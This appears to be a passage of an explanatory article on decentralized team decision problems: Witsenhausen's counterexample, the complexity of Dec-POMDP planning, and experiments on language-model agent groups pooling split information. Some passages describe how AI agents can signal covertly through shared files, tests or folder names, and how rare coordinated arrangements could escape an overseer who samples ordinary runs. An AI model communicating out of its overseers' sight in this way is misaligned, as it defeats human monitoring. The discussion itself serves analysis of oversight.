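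A search can also get stuck at better policies. In *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem*, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2016) treat the problem as a game between a leader, who wants to stay close to both X₀ and the follower, and a follower, who sees the leader's choice through noise. They prove that when σ is large and k is roughly 1/σ, some equilibria with sloped steps are local minima of the team's cost. Different numbers of steps give different minima. Some are within a constant factor of the optimum, but a method that only makes small improvements gives no way to tell whether it has reached one of those.

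### How much worse linear policies can be

Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that, for suitable values of k and σ, the best linear policy can have a cost arbitrarily many times that of a policy that rounds X₀ to evenly spaced values.

*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) shows that the proof is short if the noise is bounded. Suppose the noise is always smaller than some number b. Agent 1 moves X₀ to the nearest multiple of 2b, which is never more than b away. Agent 2 rounds Y to the nearest multiple of 2b and always recovers X₁ exactly. The cost is at most k²b², however large σ is.

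Under a linear policy, if agent 1's average squared effort is at least σ²/4, that effort alone adds at least k²σ²/4 to the cost. If it is less, then X₁ has a standard deviation of at least σ/2, and agent 2's error is at least σ²/(σ² + 4). Suppose the noise is uniform between −√3 and √3, so its variance is 1, and let σ = 100 and k = 0.01. Then the cost of rounding is at most 0.0003, while the cost of every linear policy is at least 0.25.

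Normally distributed noise has no bound, so agent 2 occasionally mistakes one value for another, but rounding can still have a much lower cost than the best linear policy. In an example from Grover, Park and Sahai with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the best linear policy has a cost of about 1, while rounding to values 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, over a thousand times lower.

They also prove that no joint policy in this example can cost less than 0.00032, so rounding is within a factor of three of the best possible. For every k and σ, either a rounding policy or a simple linear policy, whichever has the lower cost, is within a constant factor of optimal. In numerical calculations, that factor never exceeds 8. This may be more useful to an overseer than an exact solution, because the team can use a simple rule and the overseer can bound how much a better one would reduce the cost.

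### The exact boundary

Signalling stops being worthwhile when effort is expensive enough. Lu and Li proved exactly where this happens. Linear policies are optimal if and only if k is at least

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ² q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

This applies when σ is above 1/2. When σ is 1/2 or less, k_c is zero and linear policies are optimal however heavily effort is penalized. On the boundary and above it, the optimal policies are also unique, apart from changes of probability zero.

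For σ = 5, the second equation becomes 25q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1, and its solution is q ≈ 0.01943. Then

k_c(5) ≈ 1.98057 × 0.99981 ≈ 1.980

The standard test case, with k = 0.2, is therefore far inside the nonlinear region. As σ grows, k_c approaches 2.

The boundary comes from considering extreme values of X₀. Suppose the agents follow the best linear policy except when X₀ is above some very large threshold T. Agent 1 then moves X₀ to a single point cT, where c is slightly more than 1, and agent 2 subtracts exactly cT whenever Y is close to it. Most values above T are only just above it, so in these cases the objective the agents minimize is about k²(c − 1)²T², compared with k²(1 − α)T² under the linear policy. The change is therefore an improvement if c is less than 1 + √(1 − α). But cT must also be far enough out that agent 2 rarely sees a value near it by accident, which requires c to exceed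 √(α² + 1/σ²). If some c meets both conditions, the linear policy isn't optimal. Lu and Li show that if none does, the linear policy beats every alternative, however different from this one.

Near the boundary, the gain can come entirely from events too rare to matter in practice. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 points below the boundary and found a policy that beat the best linear one at only 39 of them. They found none at the 86 points above it. An overseer who sampled ordinary runs would also struggle to detect an arrangement that the agents use only in extreme cases.

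The theorem corrects an earlier claim by Zhao and colleagues, who concluded from simulations that linear policies are suboptimal for every positive k when σ² = 10. By Lu and Li's formula, linear policies are suboptimal at this σ² only when k is below about 1.95.

Below the boundary, Lu and Li prove that no optimal policy for agent 1 is *tame*. Roughly, a tame function belongs to a mathematical system in which every definable set of numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Polynomials are tame, and so are functions made of finitely many polynomial pieces. The sine function on the whole number line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely often. If agent 1's policy were tame, the ratio X₁/X₀ would approach a limit as X₀ grew. Under an optimal policy, the ratio keeps varying between two levels however large X₀ becomes.

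Wu and Verdú had already shown that a policy made of straight pieces cannot be optimal. The new result rules out exact optimality for far more policies, including any neural network of fixed size built from the usual activation functions. A tame policy may still come arbitrarily close to the lowest cost, and seven sloped steps probably come very close in the test case.

The optimal policy is now unknown only below the boundary, though many descriptions of the problem, including those by Grover and colleagues and by Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, simply call it unknown. Above the boundary, the policy is linear, and a computer can find α by solving a single equation. Below it, the optimal policy has no simple formula, and the exact optimal cost is still unknown, even for σ = 5 and k = 0.2.

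Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a version of the problem with discrete values and arbitrary probabilities is NP-complete. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) points out that this result has no implications for the original problem, whose distributions are normal. The result does mean that we shouldn't expect a general formula that quickly gives the best policy for any pair of distributions.

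### Longer chains

Agent teams often work in longer sequences, where an agent in the middle has to understand its predecessor's output and produce something its successor can understand. Zhu and Başar model this as a chain in which the first agent sees the number exactly and each later agent sees only a noisy version of what the previous one left. They restrict every agent except the last to linear policies, so their results describe the best division of labour within that class, not the best possible policy.

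With three agents, σ = 5 and k = 0.2 for the two agents whose effort is penalized, they find three local minima. In one, the first agent cancels almost the whole number. In another, the first two do very little and leave the last to cancel it. The cost is about 0.958 in both. In the third, the first two agents share the work, and the cost falls to about 0.901.

Which of these arrangements is best depends on the size of the disturbance. Sharing is best only when the variance of X₀ is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range the first agent should do nearly everything, and above it the last agent should. The best policy switches abruptly at each end of the range. Adding a small penalty for leaving the number large after the first step also makes sharing worse than the alternatives. So a designer who tunes such a chain for one workload could find that a slightly different workload needs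 a very different division of labour.

### Is the problem just a toy?

The control theorist John Doyle questioned whether people can learn much about real systems from the counterexample. Grover and Sahai wrote their paper in response to two of his objections.

Doyle's first point was that engineers can usually install a communication channel. If agent 1 can tell agent 2 the value of X₀, it has no reason to signal through the number itself. Rotkowitz and Lall had shown that linear policies are optimal in this problem, and in more general ones, when the agents have an extremely fast, perfectly reliable channel of unlimited capacity.

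Grover and Sahai answer that real channels have limited capacity and make errors. They report that, for any finite capacity, policies that signal through the state can still outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Martins had found cases where such policies do better without using the channel at all. Linear policies do worse because they waste the channel. If X₀ is 212.4, a linear message over a noisy channel mostly conveys that X₀ is around 212, which agent 2 can already tell from its own observation. Sending the part agent 2 can't see would be more useful.

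Doyle also objected to the assumptions of normal noise and quadratic cost. Rotkowitz had shown that linear policies become optimal if the team instead minimizes the worst possible ratio of the final cost to the size of the disturbances. That criterion assumes nothing about the noise, but Grover and Sahai point out that engineers usually know roughly how large the noise can be, and that a policy designed for every conceivable disturbance has a higher cost than necessary. Once the team knows a bound on the noise, rounding again beats linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor, even if an adversary chooses both X₀ and the noise.

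These replies show that the difficulty doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on a complete absence of communication, but they don't show that it is common. Some problems with the same nonclassical information structure are easy. Bansal and Başar, whose work Lu and Li describe, proved that linear policies remain optimal if the cost contains no product of the two agents' decisions. In Witsenhausen's problem, the term (X₁ − U₂)² contains such a product because agent 2 has to match what agent 1 has done.

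### Agents that share files, code or markets

Agents that share files can signal through them. Suppose a coding agent learns from private logs that a function fails under heavy load. It can't message the agent that will work on the code next, but it can add a test that fails or move the function into a folder called "deprecated". The next agent then avoids the function without seeing the logs. Agents that set prices can similarly inform one another through public listings. Disabling messages between agents doesn't stop them from communicating, and an overseer who reads only their messages may miss part of what they tell each other.

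The mistake of judging agent 1 by its direct effect can also recur in teams of AI agents. An agent that spends time putting its results into a standard format may look inefficient if the overseer measures only that agent's output. But if the format keeps the next agent from misreading the results, penalizing the extra work makes the team worse. This is an analogy, not a consequence of the theorem. An overseer of a real team can see the benefit in the team's overall result if it tries changing both agents together. Testing changes to one agent at a time can mislead, as the table of four costs shows.

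The comparison between linear and nonlinear policies doesn't carry over to language models, which are already highly nonlinear. Lu and Li's result about tame functions doesn't either, because it depends on numbers of unlimited size. A digital agent has finitely many possible inputs, so its best policy is, in principle, a finite table.

Doyle's first objection is also stronger for language-model agents than for the control systems he had in mind. An agent can usually read a file exactly, and if agent 2 saw X₁ exactly, it could subtract that value and the team's cost would be zero. Agent 1 could also just write X₀ in a comment. The difficulty returns when agent 1 knows far more than agent 2 can take in, such as the contents of forty log files, or when agent 2 sees only a shortened or garbled version of the work. Agent 1 then has to choose what to convey, and by analogy with Grover and Sahai's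 advice about channels, a summary is more useful if it explains what the next agent couldn't learn from the code itself.

Witsenhausen's agents have another advantage. A designer fixes both policies in advance, so agent 2 knows exactly what each value of X₁ means. Agents started from separate prompts often have no agreed code and have to rely on conventions they learned in training, such as what a failing test usually means. Copies of one model probably interpret these conventions more consistently than different models do. A human overseer, or an overseer built on another model, may not share all of them, and so could see every change to the repository without knowing what the other agents learned from it.

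## Why planning for a team is NEXP-hard

Witsenhausen's two agents act once each, but agents in deployed teams usually act many times. What an agent has seen by its tenth step can depend on everything its teammates did in the first nine. A Dec-POMDP models such a team. Finding the best joint policy for one is harder than the NP-hard problems of static teams, and this difficulty doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture.

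### The model and the question

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), specify a two-agent Dec-POMDP with the following items:

- S, a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
- A₁ and A₂, the actions available to each agent
- P, a table of the probabilities that each pair of actions moves the team from one state to another
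- R, a table of the reward for each such move
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations each agent can receive
- O, a table of the probabilities of each pair of observations
- T, the horizon, which is the number of steps
- K, a threshold

Complexity theorists prefer yes-or-no questions, so the problem is to decide whether any joint policy g has an expected total reward J(g) of at least K. Finding the best achievable reward is at least as hard, because comparing that reward with K answers the question.

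Bernstein and colleagues also require the horizon T to be smaller than the number of states. Without a limit like this, a problem with a ten-digit horizon could run for billions of steps, and just writing out a policy could take far longer than their upper bound allows.

### Counting policies

A policy has to give an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. With two possible observations, there is one such sequence before the first action (the empty one), two before the second and four before the third. A policy for three steps therefore has seven entries, and with two actions there are 2⁷ ways to fill them in. In general, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A| raised to the power (|Ω|ᵀ − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) policies. For two actions and two observations, this gives:

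| Horizon | Entries in one agent's policy | Policies for one agent | Joint policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |
| 5 | 31 | 2³¹ ≈ 2.1 billion | 2⁶² ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³ ≈ 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 2²⁰⁴⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁶¹⁵ |

This growth is *doubly exponential*, because the horizon appears in the exponent of an exponent.

The number of policies alone doesn't explain why teams are hard, since a lone agent with the same actions and observations has just as many. But a lone agent can choose its actions one history at a time if it works backwards from the last step. Its work then grows with the number of histories, which is only exponential. As Koops (2024) points out in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, in a team, agent 1's best action after one history depends on what agent 2 would do after every history it might have at that moment, which depends in turn on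 agent 1's other histories. The planner therefore has to consider all these choices together.

### Four kinds of planning problem

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, which is what "fast" meant for static teams. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the ones before it. *Complete* means the same for each of these classes as for NP.

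| Who decides, and what they see | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state (MDP) | Finite | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state (POMDP) | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with private observations (Dec-POMDP) | Finite | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents with private observations (Dec-POMDP) | Infinite | Undecidable |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the first two results in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues proved the third. It is fairly easy to show that the Dec-POMDP problem is in NEXP. The certificate is the joint policy, written as one table per agent. To check it, we treat the team as a single agent that follows these tables, compute the probability of each state after every sequence of joint observations, and add up the rewards, which takes at most exponential time. In a static team the tables are short, so the static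 problem is in NP. In a Dec-POMDP with two possible observations per step and a horizon of 20, each agent's table has about a million entries, even though the problem's description might fit on a page.

*Undecidable* means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. This last result has little to do with having a team, because Madani, Hanks and Condon proved the same for a single agent that sees only part of the state. Undecidability also stops being an obstacle if later rewards count for less and a small error is acceptable. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard way to cut an infinite horizon to a finite one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Everything after step 44 is then worth less than 0.1 in total, so a planner who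 tolerates that error can ignore it. The remaining finite problem is still NEXP-hard.

### What replaces a belief

As the two-door tiger puzzle showed, an agent in a team can't plan from its belief about the state alone. Koops describes a summary sufficient for planning, which gives a probability for each combination of the state and the other agents' plans for the remaining steps. Those plans depend on what the others believe, including what they believe about the first agent. The summary's size typically grows exponentially with the horizon.

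A planner who chooses every policy in advance can use a different summary, which Peralez and colleagues call an *occupancy state*. It gives the probability of each combination of a state and one history per agent, under the policies chosen so far. The planner can update it without seeing any data, and it contains everything needed to choose the remaining actions. This turns the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker, but the new problem is much larger. In the tiger puzzle, after each agent has listened ten times, there are 2²⁰ pairs of histories and two positions for the tiger, so the occupancy state has about two million entries. The planner must also choose an action for each of an agent's 1,024 possible histories, rather than just one action.

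### A quiz about a trillion tiles

This shows only that the obvious methods are slow. To prove that every method is slow, Bernstein and colleagues showed that a fast solver for Dec-POMDPs would also solve a tiling problem already known to be NEXP-complete.

In the tiling problem, we are given a square board with n cells on each side and a short list of tile types. Rules specify which types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other, and tile type 0 must go in the top-left corner. We must decide whether we can fill the whole board without breaking a rule. This is hard because n is written in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify n = 2²⁰, which gives a board of 2⁴⁰ cells, about a trillion.

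The construction is simplest in an earlier version of the paper, first presented in 2000, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013). It turns any tiling problem into a quiz for two agents:

1. The environment picks two cells at random by flipping a coin for each binary digit of their coordinates. Agent 1 sees only the digits of the first cell, and agent 2 sees only those of the second. For n = 2²⁰ this takes 80 steps.
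2. Each agent names a tile type for its own cell.
3. The environment checks the two answers. If the cells are the same, the tiles must match. If the first cell is the top-left corner, its tile must be type 0. If the second cell is directly to the right of the first or directly below it, the rules must allow the two tiles in that arrangement.
4. The team gets a reward of 0 if the answers pass and −1 if they don't.

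The threshold K is 0, so the question is whether the agents can pass every time.

If a valid tiling exists, both agents can agree on it in advance and never fail by answering from it. Conversely, suppose they never fail. Each agent's policy assigns a tile to every cell it might receive, so it defines a complete tiling of the board. The environment can give both agents the same cell, and their tiles must then match, so the two tilings are identical. It can also give them any two neighbouring cells, so this shared tiling can't break a rule anywhere. The agents can therefore reach the threshold exactly when a valid tiling exists.

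This argument depends on the agents' observations being private. If one agent saw both cells, it could choose any two tiles that satisfy the rules for that pair and ignore the rest of the board, because its answers for different pairs wouldn't have to agree. When each agent sees only its own cell, its answer has to work for every cell its partner might have received, and the same is true of its partner's answer. The agents therefore need a plan that is consistent across a trillion cells, even though each run tests only two.

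The translation proves hardness only if the Dec-POMDP is also small. Its state therefore holds a few facts about how the two cells are related, updated as their positions are compared, because giving every pair of cells its own state would take about 10²⁴ states. For example, to check whether one number is exactly one more than another, we can compare their binary digits from right to left. With 11 (1011) and 12 (1100), the smaller number has 1s where the larger has 0s, then a 0 where the larger has a 1, and after that the digits agree. Checking this pattern requires remembering only which stage the comparison has reached. The number of states therefore grows with the number of digits in n, and the horizon stays below the number of states.

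### Agents that see everything between them

In this quiz, the agents don't know how their cells are related, even if they pool everything they currently observe. The 2002 paper proves that the planning problem is still NEXP-complete without this limitation, when two agents' current observations together always determine the state.

The difficulty in the proof is that each fact in the state must now be visible to at least one agent. If the agents learned that their cells were neighbours before naming their tiles, they could adjust their answers. So in the revised quiz, the agents name their tiles first. They then repeat the digits of their cells, and the environment compares the digits as they do so to work out how the cells are related.

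To stop the agents from giving false digits, the environment stores one randomly chosen digit of each agent's cell and imposes a penalty if the agent repeats that digit wrongly. Only the other agent can see which digit this is. With 40 digits per cell, a single false digit leads to a penalty in one run out of 40. This is enough for the proof because any chance of a penalty brings the expected reward below the threshold of 0. An agent can sometimes tell from its partner's digit that the two cells differ. The proof therefore relies on the runs in which that digit matches the same digit of the agent's own cell, so the agent can't rule out that the cells are the same.

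This problem is NEXP-complete because the two agents keep their observations private. If they shared their observations at every step, they would together form a single agent that sees the whole state, and the problem would be in P.

### Settling for nearly the best

The tiling quiz is hard only because the agents must achieve a perfect score, which weakens the argument in practice. On the trillion-cell board, suppose both agents always answer with tile type 0. They pass whenever the cells are identical or unrelated. They can fail only when the cells are neighbours in the right order, which happens about twice in a trillion runs. This policy requires no planning and comes within 0.000000000002 of a perfect score, so an overseer would gladly accept it.

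Hardness of approximation therefore needs a different proof, which Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein gave in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003). They represented teams as interactive protocols in which a checker questions several provers, and showed that some complexity bounds hold even for approximate solutions. According to Koops, this means that for some fixed ε, it is NEXP-hard to find a joint policy whose value is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1 − ε of the best. Approximation is also hard for a single agent with partial information, but Lusena and colleagues' result for that case assumes that P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved.

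### What is proved and what is conjectured

Theorists have proved that P ≠ NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. The NP-hardness results for static teams are weaker, since they rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproven. Even if P = NP, Dec-POMDPs would take exponential time in the worst case, because EXP would then equal NEXP, and the hardest problems in EXP provably take exponential time.

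EXP ≠ NEXP is only a conjecture. If it is true, some Dec-POMDPs take longer than exponential time to solve, though not necessarily doubly exponential time. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose P = NP and take any problem in NEXP. Padding its description with exponentially many blanks makes the certificate short relative to the padded description, so the padded problem is in NP and therefore in P. Solving it takes polynomial time in the padded length, which is exponential time in the original length, so EXP = NEXP. P ≠ NP was still unproved on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. EXP ≠ NEXP is therefore unproved too. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle it, because the implication runs in only one direction.

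In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how much time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles, but this changes very little for team planning. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), if a problem's certificates can be checked in T steps, a computer can find the answer in roughly 2 to the power T(log log T)³/√(log T) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, while searching through all certificates takes about 2 to the power T. For a problem in NEXP, T is exponential in the size of the problem, so the improved bound is still doubly exponential.

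### What solvers manage in practice

These worst-case results show that any fast method must fail on some Dec-POMDPs, but those might be strange tiling puzzles that no deployed team will meet. This objection deserves to be taken seriously. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems that still require P = NP, and asks what P = NP would make possible, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do.

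Researchers test Dec-POMDP solvers on a standard set of small problems. Koops's exact solver builds a joint policy one action at a time. For each unfinished policy, it computes an optimistic score, as if the agents will share some of their observations. It discards the policy if that score is below the value of a complete policy it has already found. It also merges histories when the difference between them can't matter. In the tiger puzzle, for example, hearing the tiger on the left and then the right is equivalent to hearing it in the reverse order.

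In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) settle for approximate solutions at longer horizons. They search for a joint policy in which each agent uses only its last few observations. They also compute an upper limit on the value of any joint policy by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. If the value of the policy they find is close to this limit, any other policy could improve on it only slightly.

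Koops reports these results for three of the harder problems, each with two agents. In the second, the agents push boxes, and in the third, they are rovers collecting samples on Mars. The exact solver had 30 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Problem | States | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Longest horizon solved exactly | Best value found at horizon 100 | Upper limit at horizon 100 |
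|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 170.91 | 206.44 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2433.51 | 2437.45 |
| Mars rovers | 256 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 249.92 | 264.85 |

These results are much better than the policy counts would suggest. For 12 steps of the tiger puzzle, the number of joint policies has 3,908 digits, yet the solver finds the best one in about 11 minutes. The box-pushing policy for 100 steps is provably within 0.2 per cent of the best. But the longest exact solutions cover only a dozen steps, and for 100 steps of the tiger puzzle, a gap of 17 per cent remains between the best known policy and the upper limit. These figures don't show whether a better policy exists or the limit is too high.

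Some other problems in the set are far easier. The same solver handles horizons of 1,500 to 2,000 steps for two problems in which each agent sees its own part of the world completely and can't affect the other's part. It also reaches 1,500 steps in a problem where two agents share a radio channel. The best policy there never lets both transmit at once, so the agents learn nothing useful from their observations, which concern collisions.

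A problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) finds that box pushing and Mars rovers are in one sense easier than the tiny tiger puzzle, because agents can do well in them by reacting to what they have just seen. In the tiger puzzle, agents need memory. Over 100 steps, they score −123.01 without it, 120.30 with two memory states each, and 152.04 with four. The paper calls for benchmarks in which agents need memory to do well. Until researchers have more of these, success on the large benchmarks is weak evidence about teams whose members act on long private histories.

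Planning the agents' policies jointly also makes a large difference. In the tiger puzzle at horizon 100, Peralez and colleagues' planner scores 170.91. It chooses one agent's rule at a time but accounts for everything the other agent might have heard. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that make only local improvements score −165.42 and −184.71, little better than the −200 the agents would get by listening at every step and never opening a door.

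Software is more predictable than a robot's surroundings, but predictability doesn't remove the difficulty. In a *deterministic* Dec-POMDP, the same actions in the same state always have the same result. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) points out that the number of joint histories still grows exponentially, because the agents don't know which state they started in. The solver it proposes scales to larger problems but looks for a Nash equilibrium, which for a team means a person-by-person optimal joint policy. That policy may be far from team-optimal, as the linear policy in Witsenhausen's problem is.

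### When "good enough" is enough

An overseer rarely needs the best joint policy. It may be enough for the team to complete 90 per cent of its tasks. Deciding whether any joint policy achieves this is the original decision problem with K = 0.9, so a modest target doesn't by itself make the question easier in the worst case. In practice, though, confirming that such a policy exists can be much easier than ruling it out, because the overseer can stop looking once someone finds a set of instructions that reaches 90 per cent.

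When the best attempt reaches only 80 per cent, the search may have missed a better joint policy, in which case the overseer should keep adjusting the instructions. It may also be that no joint policy can do better with what the agents see, in which case the overseer has to change who sees what. For the two-alarm problem, a few lines of arithmetic prove that 75 per cent is the limit, but for teams in general, no efficient method can always determine whether a better joint policy exists. An upper limit like the one Koops and colleagues compute will sometimes settle the question, but only if it is tight and someone has the model of the environment needed to compute it.

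Language-model teams are well outside the range of these solvers. An agent that receives one of 1,000 possible tool outputs after each action has about 10⁵⁷ possible histories over 20 steps, and real tool outputs are far more varied. Developers compare a limited number of prompts and arrangements instead of filling in a table with an action for every history, and the models generalize to histories that nobody considered. The theorem doesn't imply that this will work badly, only that no efficient procedure of this kind can guarantee finding the best joint policy, or one within a small fixed margin of it, for every team. Any such guarantee has to rely on some special feature of the team.

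How much communication helps depends on its timing. If every agent receives every observation before the next action, the team is equivalent to a single agent. If the agents share observations less often, much of the difficulty can return. Bernstein and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ooi and colleagues for agents that pool their information every k steps. The number of states it has to consider grows doubly exponentially with k.

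## How language-model teams handle information that is split between them

Language-model agents can often share their observations easily, since a private fact may fit in one sentence and nothing stops an agent from sending it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether they do.

### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden-profile* task in 1985 to study how groups of people pool what they know. All the members get the same facts, which favour a wrong answer, and each member also gets facts that nobody else has. Together, the private facts show which answer is right. The members discuss the question and then vote.

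*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes an example in which four agents choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it but it also has a driveway. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two of these private facts together count against West City and the other two against East Town, so the right choice is North Hill.

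No private fact settles the question alone, so an agent can underrate what it knows. If the other three agents keep quiet, an agent that speaks up can help rule out only one of the two wrong answers. The group can therefore get stuck, like the two agents that both chose the old file format. But the hardness of team planning is no obstacle here, because a good joint policy is easy to find. Every agent states everything it knows, and the group then decides as a single agent would.

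In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents were tested on tasks of this kind, choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. When the agents ran on Mythos 5, a majority of the group voted for the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes. For the other models, the figure was between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each model completed 400 episodes, so chance can explain only a few percentage points of these differences. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, which is better than every model except Mythos 5.

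HiddenBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 65 tasks, most of which have four agents choosing among three options. Across 15 models, groups with the facts split between them were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67 per cent in groups and 98 per cent alone with all the facts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only their own. This selection guarantees a gap before discussion, but it doesn't explain why discussion fails to close it.

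People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups improved from 12.5 per cent before discussion to 38.5 per cent after it, while people given all the facts reached 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 agents improved from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent, although they did better than people when given all the facts, reaching 73.3 per cent. The contrast between people and language models is clearer in a different reasoning task, in which groups choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) tracks the cards that only one member picked at the start. Human groups almost always discussed these cards early, whereas language-model groups often never mentioned them.

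The obvious remedies were of limited help. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. An instruction to share all information raised its accuracy only to 46.7 per cent. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven, though Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each group size above four.

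### Facts that never arrive and facts that go unused

A group can fail because a decisive fact never reached the agents who needed it, or because it reached them and they ignored or misjudged it. The theorems about teams assume ideal reasoning, so they describe only the first kind of failure. They don't predict these results even for that kind, because ideal agents with an open channel would have shared the fact.

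To test whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they were stated. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion after each round helped much less (accuracy was 24.1 and 71.3 per cent), presumably because a summary can't include facts that no agent has shared.

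Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran the HiddenBench tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and found that agents in ordinary discussions stated only 1.7 per cent of their private facts in full. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for matching text and missed paraphrases. But the groups voted correctly only 25 per cent of the time, while the same model given every fact was right 90 per cent of the time. A fresh copy of the model was right 26 per cent of the time with the complete transcript and 36 per cent of the time without it. An overseer who stored every message between these agents would therefore still lack most of the evidence.

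Stronger models make much better use of complete information, but they have improved less at pooling it. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report HiddenBench results for 12 models, including these:

| Model | Correct when every agent has all the facts | Correct after ordinary discussion of split facts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27% | 9% | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 15% | 48 |
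| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 28% | 54 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 95% | 43% | 52 |

The smallest of these models usually fails even when it has all the facts, so its main problem is reasoning. DeepSeek-v4-Pro rarely fails when it has them all, so nearly all of its failures come from splitting the facts between agents. Skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at pooling information. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, is much weaker than Qwen3-32B with full information (61 per cent) but does better in discussion (35 per cent). Mythos 5 scored 85 per cent in Anthropic's test, which suggests that failures to pool information are now becoming less common too, at least for the strongest model tested.

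Failures of reasoning still occur, and one kind arises only in groups. In another experiment, Imel and colleagues scripted the discussion so that agents stated every fact. A separate copy of the model then answered using notes that labelled each fact with the agents who had stated it. When the private facts supported the right answer and the shared ones the wrong answer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right 73 per cent of the time with the labels and 97 per cent without them. The labels had led the model to give extra weight to facts that several agents repeated. The agents repeated those facts because the experimenters had given them to everyone, so the extra weight was unwarranted. It would have been sensible if the agents had discovered the facts independently.

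### Getting agents to speak up

Most groups fail to bring out what their members know, so changing how they talk can help a great deal. Li and colleagues tried two rounds in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading answer might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence before voting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, though nobody had told the agents that their information differed.

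Babu and colleagues went further by adding a controller that steers the conversation. At each turn, it can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or offer new evidence, or call on an agent that has said little. It checks its choice by trying the possible interventions on copies of the discussion, which takes more computation than ordinary conversation. The version with fixed rules averaged 83 per cent accuracy across the 12 models, against 26 per cent for agents that simply took turns. When they removed one intervention at a time, accuracy fell most without the option of calling on quiet agents.

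These gains may partly reflect the design of the tasks. In a hidden profile, the facts that few agents know are always the useful ones, so a team could score well just by favouring rare facts. Imel and colleagues built a benchmark, CrossProfile, that removes this pattern. In one task, a hospital chooses a scanner supplier. The task's eight versions use the same sentences but change which agents hold the supporting, misleading and irrelevant facts. When memory was limited, a rule that kept the rarest facts led to the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time if the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared. Accuracy fell to between 18 and 40 per cent when the misleading facts were private and the useful ones shared. For the two smaller models, the rule did no better on average than keeping facts at random.

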